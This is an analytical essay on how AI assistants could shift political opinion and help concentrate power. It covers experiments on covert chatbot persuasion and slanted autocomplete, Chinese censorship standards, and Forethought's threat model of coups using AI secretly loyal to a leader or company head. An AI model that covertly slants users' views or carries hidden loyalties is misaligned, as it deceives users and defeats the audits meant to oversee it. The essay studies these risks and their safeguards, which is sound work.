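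Readers comparing each answer with the previous week's would probably have missed that shift. The newspaper found it by asking the same questions over time and comparing the answers. Anyone can run such a test on a public assistant. Publishing an assistant's instructions helps less if the company changes the assistant through training, because those changes don't appear in the instructions.

Grok's reach is also limited. Eight percent of US adults say they ever use it, and its worldwide share of web visits was 1.9 percent in October 2026. Anyone who disliked its answers could easily switch to another assistant. If the dominant assistant changed in the same way, far more people would get the altered answers.

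### Government pressure on content

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, which under the order means not favouring "dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The order covers only government purchases, so a company can still sell a different version to the public. But maintaining two versions costs money, and suppliers have seen from the government's treatment of Anthropic that disagreeing with it can be expensive.

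That same month, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Microsoft's assistant had reportedly declined to give a ranking. The US Constitution protects companies from many direct orders about what to publish, but responding to an investigation can take time and money even if no legal action follows.

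China regulates the answers directly. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. A 2024 technical standard sets out how companies should test for this. They need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of those used in a test. A model can't pass by avoiding politics altogether, because companies also need 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system and culture that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of them.

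Chinese users can choose among many assistants, including Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek, but this gives them little protection because every assistant has to follow the same rules. The rules also affect users in other countries. DeepSeek's chatbot has declined to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings with users abroad, and it received 32 percent of Russian visits to the seven assistants in Momentic's comparison. Other companies can run DeepSeek's published models without the chatbot's filters, though some censorship may remain in the models.

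### Whether people trust assistants and check them

Most people are wary of getting news from assistants. Only 20 percent of the Reuters Institute's respondents trust news from chatbots, compared with 37 percent who trust most news most of the time. In an Ofcom survey reported by Xinhua, 56 percent of British adults said they trust news written by AI less than news written by people. Distrust gives less protection to people who use chatbots, since 44 percent of them trust the news they get this way, against 17 percent of non-users. A single survey can't show whether trust leads people to use chatbots or using chatbots makes people trust them more.

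Forty-two percent of people who get news from chatbots say they always or often click through to the original source, and they are more likely than search engine users to give verification as their reason. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) cites a survey in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they click on links. Both figures are self-reported, so they may be inaccurate.

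Current users are also unusually interested in news. Thirty-eight percent belong to the group that follows it most closely, compared with 22 percent of the public, so they probably have other sources to check an answer against. People who start using assistants later may not have those sources.

Assistants can also make people better informed. About three in ten Americans say chatbots help keep them informed, while 5 percent say the opposite. In experiments published in 2025 by Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, people who researched political topics with an assistant gained as much accurate knowledge as people who searched the internet themselves. Other experiments have tested whether assistants change people's political opinions.

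This benefit could be largest where other informational checks are weak. A third of people who use chatbots for news have asked one how reliable a source is, and this use ranks particularly high in Turkey, Hungary and Hong Kong. An assistant run by a foreign company can help people question a broadcaster their government controls. But governments can also act against assistants. In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after the chatbot posted insults about President Erdoğan.

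## Experiments on how far AI can shift political opinion

If the owner of an AI assistant wanted to change its users' politics, the assistant would usually have to do so while helping them with something else. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the closest test of this so far. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, while the other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. One of those two groups then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

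Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because researchers assigned people to persuasive conversations, which a chatbot can't force on its users.

### AI against debate champions and canvassers

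AI is now more persuasive than skilled humans in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Participants then exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

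The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. Forty-three returned after studying the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
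| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

These points measure average agreement on a 100-point scale, whereas the 1 and 21 points in the eight-week experiment refer to the share of people who support a policy. If everyone's agreement rose from 40 to 45, the average would rise by 5 points, but nobody would have moved from opposing the policy to supporting it.

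The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group, and people who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

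Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the researchers surveyed 2,782 people from the policy experiments again. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Facts, true and false

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes an AI persuasive, testing 19 models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain. On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. In a follow-up a month later with people who had talked to one of the models, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

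Tailoring arguments to each person added less than a point. Telling a model to offer plenty of facts and evidence worked much better, making it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Training also mattered a great deal. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect to gain from a hundred times as much computing power. A company could therefore make its assistant more persuasive without users noticing anything except more detailed answers. Others could do the same cheaply, since extra training made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as one of the GPT-4o versions.

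The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. About 81 percent of all the models' claims were accurate, but telling the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts lowered its accuracy from 78 percent to 62 percent. False claims didn't seem to make the models more persuasive, because telling a model to invent evidence made it no more convincing. A model that has to produce many facts may simply get more of them wrong. In the 2026 experiments, participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

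AI can mislead people about as well as it can inform them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief in the theory. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and a later correction reversed the harm. Both remedies require someone who wants people to know the truth, either the person who writes the AI's instructions or someone else who can reach the same audience.

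### Slants that users do not notice

Several experiments have found that a chatbot's hidden slant can change people's views quickly. In Fisher, Feng and colleagues' *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans used a chatbot that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, they asked it about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. In the other, they acted as mayor and divided a city budget among four services, with feedback from the chatbot.

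People often moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and Republicans who used the liberal one cut public safety's share by 6.6. Participants who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. However, a liberal chatbot made neither party more favourable to liberal proposals than a neutral chatbot did, apparently because the neutral one also moved people towards them.

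AI can also influence people by helping them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that tended to suggest arguments for one side. The assistant changed both what they wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

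Two later experiments, with 2,582 people, used autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a sentence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that participants' views again moved towards the positions the AI's suggestions favoured. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most participants did not realise that the suggestions were slanted. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning participants before or after they wrote made no difference to the shift in their views.

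Warnings may work better against open argument than against autocomplete suggestions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a little teaching about AI gave people some protection. One possible reason for the difference is that people can recognise an argument and look for its weak points, whereas someone who accepts an autocomplete suggestion has, in a sense, made the argument themselves.

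### Why the results differ

The gap between 1 and 21 points probably has more to do with the amount of argument than with whether the persuasion was hidden. Fisher and colleagues' participants didn't know what their chatbot was trying to do, yet they changed their minds within minutes. They had to exchange at least three messages with it about the subject, while people in the eight-week experiment encountered a covert argument only when the policy happened to come up. The open conversation was entirely about the policy. It also came after the eight weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade.

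A chatbot that holds a political position may also have to argue for it to shift people's opinions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), conversations moved people an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position, but the effect came from models that researchers had told to argue for it. Models that simply gave information had no detectable effect. The evidence is mixed, though, because in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), even an AI that had not been told to take a side shifted opinions in spoken conversations.

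AI's effect on opinion also depends on how much people already know and care about a subject. Most of Fisher and colleagues' participants probably had no firm views on covenant marriage. By contrast, most voters had heard a great deal about the 2024 US presidential race. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that a six-minute conversation with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was still about four times the average effect of the political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. But chatbots had larger effects in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, which were also familiar to voters, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

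Most participants were also paid for their attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections and found few. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7 percent replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 people would lead to 170 to 340 conversations of that length. The cost of reaching people also offsets much of what AI saves. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that the full cost of persuading a voter is $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

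Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet Democrats did about four points better than their polls in key races. This is weak evidence that the advertising failed, since many other things affect an election and Republicans might have done worse without it. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI advertising can decide an election on its own.

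The owner of a popular assistant doesn't have to compete for attention as a campaign does, because people use the assistant every day. But they mostly use it for recipes, emails or homework, and an assistant that kept bringing up tax policy would annoy them and reveal its slant, as Grok did when it raised South Africa in unrelated conversations. The eight-week experiment is therefore the best guide to what an owner could do in secret, although it covers only one policy.

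Finally, participants in these experiments usually heard from one persuader and no opponent. In an election, the other side replies, as do friends, newspapers and rival assistants. Costello and colleagues found that corrections reversed false beliefs, which suggests that such replies matter. Experiments from Britain and the United States may therefore understate how far AI could shift opinion in a country where the government controlled most of the media and could also influence the assistants, because replies would matter less there.

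### What a 1-point shift would do in an election

Suppose a country has 10 million voters, and 40 percent of them use the same assistant. That figure is invented, and it is far higher than the share of people who now get news from any assistant. The assistant covertly favours one of two candidates, and as a result, 1 in 100 of its users switches to that candidate. That is 40,000 people, or 0.4 percent of all voters.

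Each of these people moves a vote from one candidate to the other, so the gap between the candidates changes by 0.8 points. A candidate who would have lost by 49.7 percent to 50.3 would win by 50.1 to 49.9, but one who would have lost by 45 to 55 would still lose by more than nine points. If another 20 percent of voters used a rival assistant with an equally strong slant in the opposite direction, the net shift among all voters would be only 0.2 percent.

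So a shift this small would decide only close contests, though a few seats can matter even in a landslide, as they did for the Hungarian opposition's two-thirds majority.

### Whether small shifts accumulate

A covert slant would be more dangerous if each year's shift added to the last. Suppose that each year of use moves the assistant's users by another 1 point, and that a share *r* of any earlier shift survives from one year to the next. After *n* years, the total shift among users is

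1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If nothing fades, *r* is 1 and the shift is *n* points. If half survives each year, the shift never exceeds 2 points, however long people use the assistant.

| Share that survives each year | Shift among users after ten years | Shift among all voters |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 2.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 80% | 4.5 points | 1.8 points |
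| 100% | 10 points | 4.0 points |

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that 14 percent of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months (first row). If covert persuasion fades as quickly, ten years of it would do little more than one year. But their participants usually had only one conversation about each issue, and nobody kept reminding them of it. An assistant that repeated its arguments might slow the fading. Each repetition could also have less effect than the last, if the most easily persuaded people change their minds first.

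No experiment has tested whether political persuasion by AI accumulates over years. Velez and colleagues come closest. Their result is reassuring but covers a short period, with eight weeks of repetition adding up to only 1 point. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of four rounds of conversations between AI and 770 Italian adults, who reported how persuaded they were in each round. It should help researchers study how the effect changes with repetition, but four rounds are not much like years of daily use. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list repeated conversations among the topics that still need testing.

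Some evidence from outside politics suggests that an AI's influence can build up over repeated interactions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, seeing a biased AI's answer after each judgment. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and their own judgments became more biased. But these were quick judgments about strangers' faces, on which people had no reason to hold firm views, and they have more reason to resist an AI that contradicts their politics.

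AI could also have a lasting influence without changing anyone's position. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but the AI could not make them more confident. Someone who is less sure that a new law is an abuse of power may be less willing to protest against it, even if they would still give the same answer in a survey. That could make it harder for citizens to act together.

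### Choosing what people hear about

An assistant can also influence politics by affecting which topics people hear about. Suppose someone asks for a weekly summary of political news. The assistant gives five accurate stories about prices, crime and a royal wedding, but leaves out a change to how the government appoints the electoral commission. The person's opinions stay the same, but they can't object to a change they haven't heard about.

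Almost all the experiments above would miss this, because the researchers chose the question and then measured people's answers to it. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the possibility that an AI running a platform could manipulate its recommendations. The closest research is about writing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examines how people engage with the ideas an AI suggests as they write. It notes that earlier studies showed that slanted suggestions affect opinions but didn't explain in detail how new ideas enter the text.

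Researchers could test the effect of omissions directly by giving two groups daily summaries of the same news for several months, with one version leaving out most stories about courts and elections. They could then ask both groups which events they had heard of and which issues they considered important. The omissions would probably make little difference for a scandal that was on every television channel, but they would matter more for technical changes that few other sources report. Elected leaders often remove checks on their power through such changes.

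## Slow and fast routes to concentrated power compared

A leader who removes checks one at a time needs years and the help or indifference of many people. With AI far more capable than today's, a small group might seize control of a country within days, with almost no help from others. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes this fast route in detail and also covers how AI could help an elected leader remove checks gradually.

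### How AI could make coups easier

Soldiers or other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but rarely in mature democracies. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains that a military coup depends largely on what soldiers expect of one another. Most want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so a minority can succeed if the rest believe it has already won. American soldiers would be hard to convince of this because they expect their colleagues to stay loyal to the Constitution. Coup leaders also need civilians to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it eventually handed power to a more democratic one.

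Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove both obstacles. If AI systems and robots did the work of soldiers and officials and obeyed a leader personally, that leader would no longer have to win people over, before or after the coup. Systems that appeared to serve the government could also be secretly loyal to the head of the company that built them. A few people with exclusive access to the best AI could use its skill in strategy, persuasion or hacking against opponents who had nothing comparable.

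These arguments concern AI that outperforms the best human experts, and no coup of this kind has happened. AI would not automatically obey one leader, since many people would insist that military systems follow the law. But a head of state often has lawful command of the armed forces and could use it to demand obedience, and the threat of war would leave little time to argue. Davidson thinks it might be completely legal under current US law to program military robots to follow the president's instructions.

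Forethought's proposed safeguards include training AI to follow the law, letting independent auditors look for secret loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and giving legislatures and oversight bodies access to capable models. A determined leader could remove some of these, but Forethought expects many potential coup leaders to be opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. The safeguards have to be in place before AI can help anyone much with a coup, so a slow takeoff would leave more time to build them.

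### What AI could add to backsliding

AI could also help leaders concentrate power without a coup. Governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. Suppose a charity regulator can inspect 1 percent of charities a year. With cheap AI it could inspect all of them, find a late form or a missing signature at most of them, and prosecute only those that criticise the government. Each prosecution would be lawful, and a court hearing one case might never see the pattern.

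Forethought is especially concerned about AI replacing staff in institutions meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. It also expects AI to cause turmoil through job losses and rivalry between countries, and notes that researchers have linked such turmoil to both coups and backsliding.

Davidson describes the slow removal of checks as a struggle in which both sides manoeuvre. In Venezuela, opponents briefly detained Hugo Chávez in 2002, but he returned to office and kept weakening the limits on his power. A leader whose AI gave much better advice than the opposition's could win more of these contests. Davidson also thinks mature democracies resist military coups much better than they resist the gradual removal of checks. Hungary was one of his examples, though Hungarians have since voted Viktor Orbán out.

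| | Slow erosion | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Usually an elected leader and their party, sometimes companies that supply them | A head of state, military officers or the heads of an AI company |
| Which checks fail | Often the press, courts and election rules first, and material checks as AI replaces workers | Material checks first, because soldiers and officials can no longer refuse; courts then have nobody to enforce their rulings |
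| Warning given | Years of small changes whose meaning people dispute | Perhaps none until the seizure, which is then obvious |
| People who must cooperate | Thousands of officials and enough voters or legislators, but fewer as AI replaces officials | Perhaps a handful |
| Chance of reversal | Reasonable in the first few years, poor after about ten | Unknown, but probably low if AI has replaced soldiers and workers |

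The entries for slow erosion come mostly from real countries, though AI played little part in that erosion. The entries for AI-enabled coups are predictions. The prediction about reversal matters most, because a coup that people could undo within a year would be far less dangerous than one that lasted for generations.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar discussed how long such a regime might last. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union fell partly because it competed with states that worked better. If one government came to dominate the world, it would have no rivals to defeat or outperform it. Several powerful governments might also use AI to enforce a permanent agreement to divide resources among themselves, if that proves technically possible. Hadshar is sceptical of claims that anything will last forever, but thinks even ten years of such rule would be worth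 preventing.

### Why resistance might fail at either speed

Hadshar gives two reasons why people might fail to stop a concentration of power that almost nobody wants. Change could be too fast for institutions that developed over centuries to work at human speed. Or people might not understand what was happening, because events were confusing, because only the powerful had the best AI, or because someone was deliberately misleading them.

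The second reason doesn't require a fast takeoff. A billionaire might see technology companies making deals with ministers and be unable to tell ordinary lobbying from a change that would permanently cost him his influence. He might also be getting richer and worry more about a possible war. Hadshar thinks damaged public understanding could matter more in a slow takeoff, because people need time to turn control of information into power.

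She therefore distinguishes between routes that need a sudden leap in capability, such as a company secretly building an army of robots, and routes that don't. In one route of the second kind, a head of state could buy AI from several competing companies and have it trained to be loyal to them personally. This could happen only if checks on the executive were already weak and the companies failed to coordinate a refusal.

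Another slow route, in which governments gradually stop depending on their citizens for revenue, might lead to concentrated power even where institutions seemed strong. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil, perhaps because its institutions are sound or, as Hadshar suggests, because oil supplies a smaller share of its revenue. By her rough figures, that share is about 30 percent in Norway, compared with 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. If the share is what matters, a democracy that remained stable with 30 percent of its revenue coming from AI might still fail at 90 percent.

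If AI stayed at its present level forever, Hadshar would worry only about moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. She also accepts that institutions would probably respond in time if the world kept changing at its usual speed. But she expects AI to make events move much faster than people are used to, even without a sudden leap.

Hadshar thinks it matters more whether anyone is deliberately seeking power than whether the change is sudden or gradual. A president might spend ten years carrying out a plan to take power, while competition between AI companies might ruin public debate in one year without anyone planning it. Whether the change is deliberate affects which remedies would work. An audit for secret loyalties could expose a conspirator, but it wouldn't help with a ministry that had stopped employing people who could question its software without seeking power by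 doing so. Better information about what AI companies are doing would help in both cases.

Others think slowness clearly lowers the danger, because it gives rivals and institutions more time to respond and lets people see weaker versions of a dangerous system before stronger ones arrive. This is probably true of coups that depend on a large technological lead. The argument is weaker when a leader can buy what he needs from several suppliers. Years without a disaster can also make people less careful, because each quiet year makes earlier warnings look exaggerated.

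### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a similar distinction between sudden and gradual danger in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which is about the risk of human extinction or irrecoverable decline. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, extremely advanced AI causes an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and lost trust gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

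The accumulative route therefore also ends suddenly. If a country has spent years losing trusted newspapers, independent officials and public confidence in elections, a cyberattack could set off a crisis in which each failure causes others. An observer who saw only the final week might blame the attack, although it would have done much less damage ten years earlier.

Kasirzadeh makes a good case that present harms and existential risks are not separate subjects. But she does not try to say where the critical thresholds lie, which makes the accumulative hypothesis hard to test. Without those thresholds, we can't tell whether a country that has absorbed many small harms is resilient or close to collapse. Her hypothesis also only partly fits power concentration, because power can become concentrated without a collapse. A government that had escaped its checks might keep the hospitals open and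 the economy growing for decades, giving people less reason to rebel than a collapse would.

### Adding up the yearly risk

A small risk that lasts for many years can exceed a large risk that soon passes. Suppose a fast takeoff lasts two years and has a 20 percent chance of ending in concentrated power. A slow takeoff lasts 20 years, with a 1.5 percent chance each year. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured either risk. If *p* is the yearly chance and *n* the number of years, the total chance is

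1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.015 and *n* at 20, that comes to about 26 percent. The slow takeoff is more dangerous overall, even though a year of the fast one is about seven times as dangerous as a year of the slow one.

If people later reverse half of the slow cases and none of the fast ones, the chance of lasting concentration in a slow takeoff falls to 13 percent, and the fast takeoff becomes the more dangerous one.

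| Yearly chance in a slow takeoff | Total over 20 years | Total if people reverse half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 18% | 9% |
| 1.5% | 26% | 13% |
| 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3% | 46% | 23% |

Without any reversals, the slow takeoff is more dangerous than the fast one, with its assumed 20 percent risk, whenever the yearly chance is above about 1.1 percent. If people reverse half the cases, that threshold rises to about 2.5 percent. Someone who is sure that slow progress is safer must therefore be fairly confident about both the yearly chance and the chance of recovery. The recovery rates of past democracies are a poor guide to that chance, because they vary widely with the definition of recovery and predate capable AI. People might also reverse some fast seizures. If they reversed a third, the fast takeoff's risk would fall to about 13 percent, and the two takeoffs would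 be equally dangerous.

The formula treats each year's chance as independent of what happened before, but events in one year affect the risk in later years. If a court loses its independence in the fifth year, every later year becomes more dangerous. If the yearly chance rises steadily from 0.5 percent in the first year to 2.5 percent in the twentieth, the total is still about 26 percent, but someone judging by the early years would have predicted about 10 percent. The chance could also fall over time, for example if an early scandal led to better laws.

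Uncertainty about the strength of a country's institutions also affects the total risk. Suppose half of all countries have institutions strong enough to reduce their risk to zero, while the other half face a risk of 3 percent a year. The average risk in the first year is again 1.5 percent, but the average total over 20 years is 23 percent instead of 26. Each quiet year would then be some evidence that a country is one of the strong ones.

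The calculation also leaves out the end of a slow takeoff. After 20 years, AI would be about as capable as after two years of fast takeoff, and somebody might attempt a coup then. If countries that had escaped concentration until then faced a 5 percent chance of it at that stage, the total for a slow takeoff would rise from 26 percent to about 30 percent, before accounting for any reversals.

### How fast AI is advancing now

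AI capabilities are improving very quickly. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

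At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. The states' lawsuit over Medicaid data has already lasted more than a year, so judges can easily end up ruling on technology that has changed a great deal since the case began. The trend seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although an error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3.

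AI is also speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's AI capabilities had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI itself. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from this that AI is making researchers perhaps ten times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, whose growth AI has not sped up in the same way.

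In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. In August, even the member of the group who expected the fastest progress put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 percent.

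Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that AI does much worse on real work than on tests. He finds that, when AI has to succeed 80 percent of the time, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times those AI manages inside OpenAI and 41 times those it manages inside Google. This gives good reason not to assume that AI can already run a ministry. But the comparison concerns what AI can do today, and the companies' own figures could still rise quickly.

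These findings make a fast takeoff a serious possibility, but they cover only what AI can do and how quickly companies improve it. Governments could still take years to adopt it. Hadshar finds slow military procurement less reassuring than it sounds, because an army that has bought little AI has little practice in vetting it. She would prefer steady adoption to years of delay followed by a rush.

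Outsiders also have trouble checking the pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions, so the public knows more about Anthropic than about many other companies. But if a company pulled far ahead of its rivals, legislators might learn of it late and have to accept much of the evidence without being able to check it.

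### How slow erosion could prepare a fast seizure

One route can also follow the other. Forethought points out that by the time a government automates its armed forces, AI may already have helped the head of state remove important checks. Davidson thinks an automated military could then secure the leader's gains, because the last obstacle had been that soldiers would probably refuse to cooperate.

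In a hypothetical case, a president spends eight years weakening checks on his power, before AI can replace many soldiers. He appoints most of the constitutional court, replaces the officials who inspect government departments, and moves the police and tax office onto one company's software. Voters or legislators approve each change, and he could still lose the next election. In the ninth year, much better AI becomes available, and he orders military systems that put his instructions first.

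In a country with intact checks, inspectors might expose the order, a court might block it, and the supplier might refuse because it could afford to lose the contract. Here the inspectors and judges owe the president their jobs, and the supplier depends on his government for most of its income. It took him eight years to reach the point where he needs only a few people to agree. He need not have planned a coup at the start, because the weakened checks would give a successor or a general the same opportunity.

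Sudden change can also speed up slow erosion. For example, a financial crash caused by AI could lead a legislature to grant emergency powers that the executive then keeps.

This kind of preparation makes it hard to say how much of the danger comes from speed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fast takeoff has a 10 percent chance of ending in a seizure of power if checks are intact and a 30 percent chance if they are already weak. If checks have a 40 percent chance of being weak when the takeoff begins, the overall chance of a seizure is 18 percent. Keeping checks intact would cut it to 10 percent without slowing AI, even though every seizure this prevented would have looked like a sudden coup.
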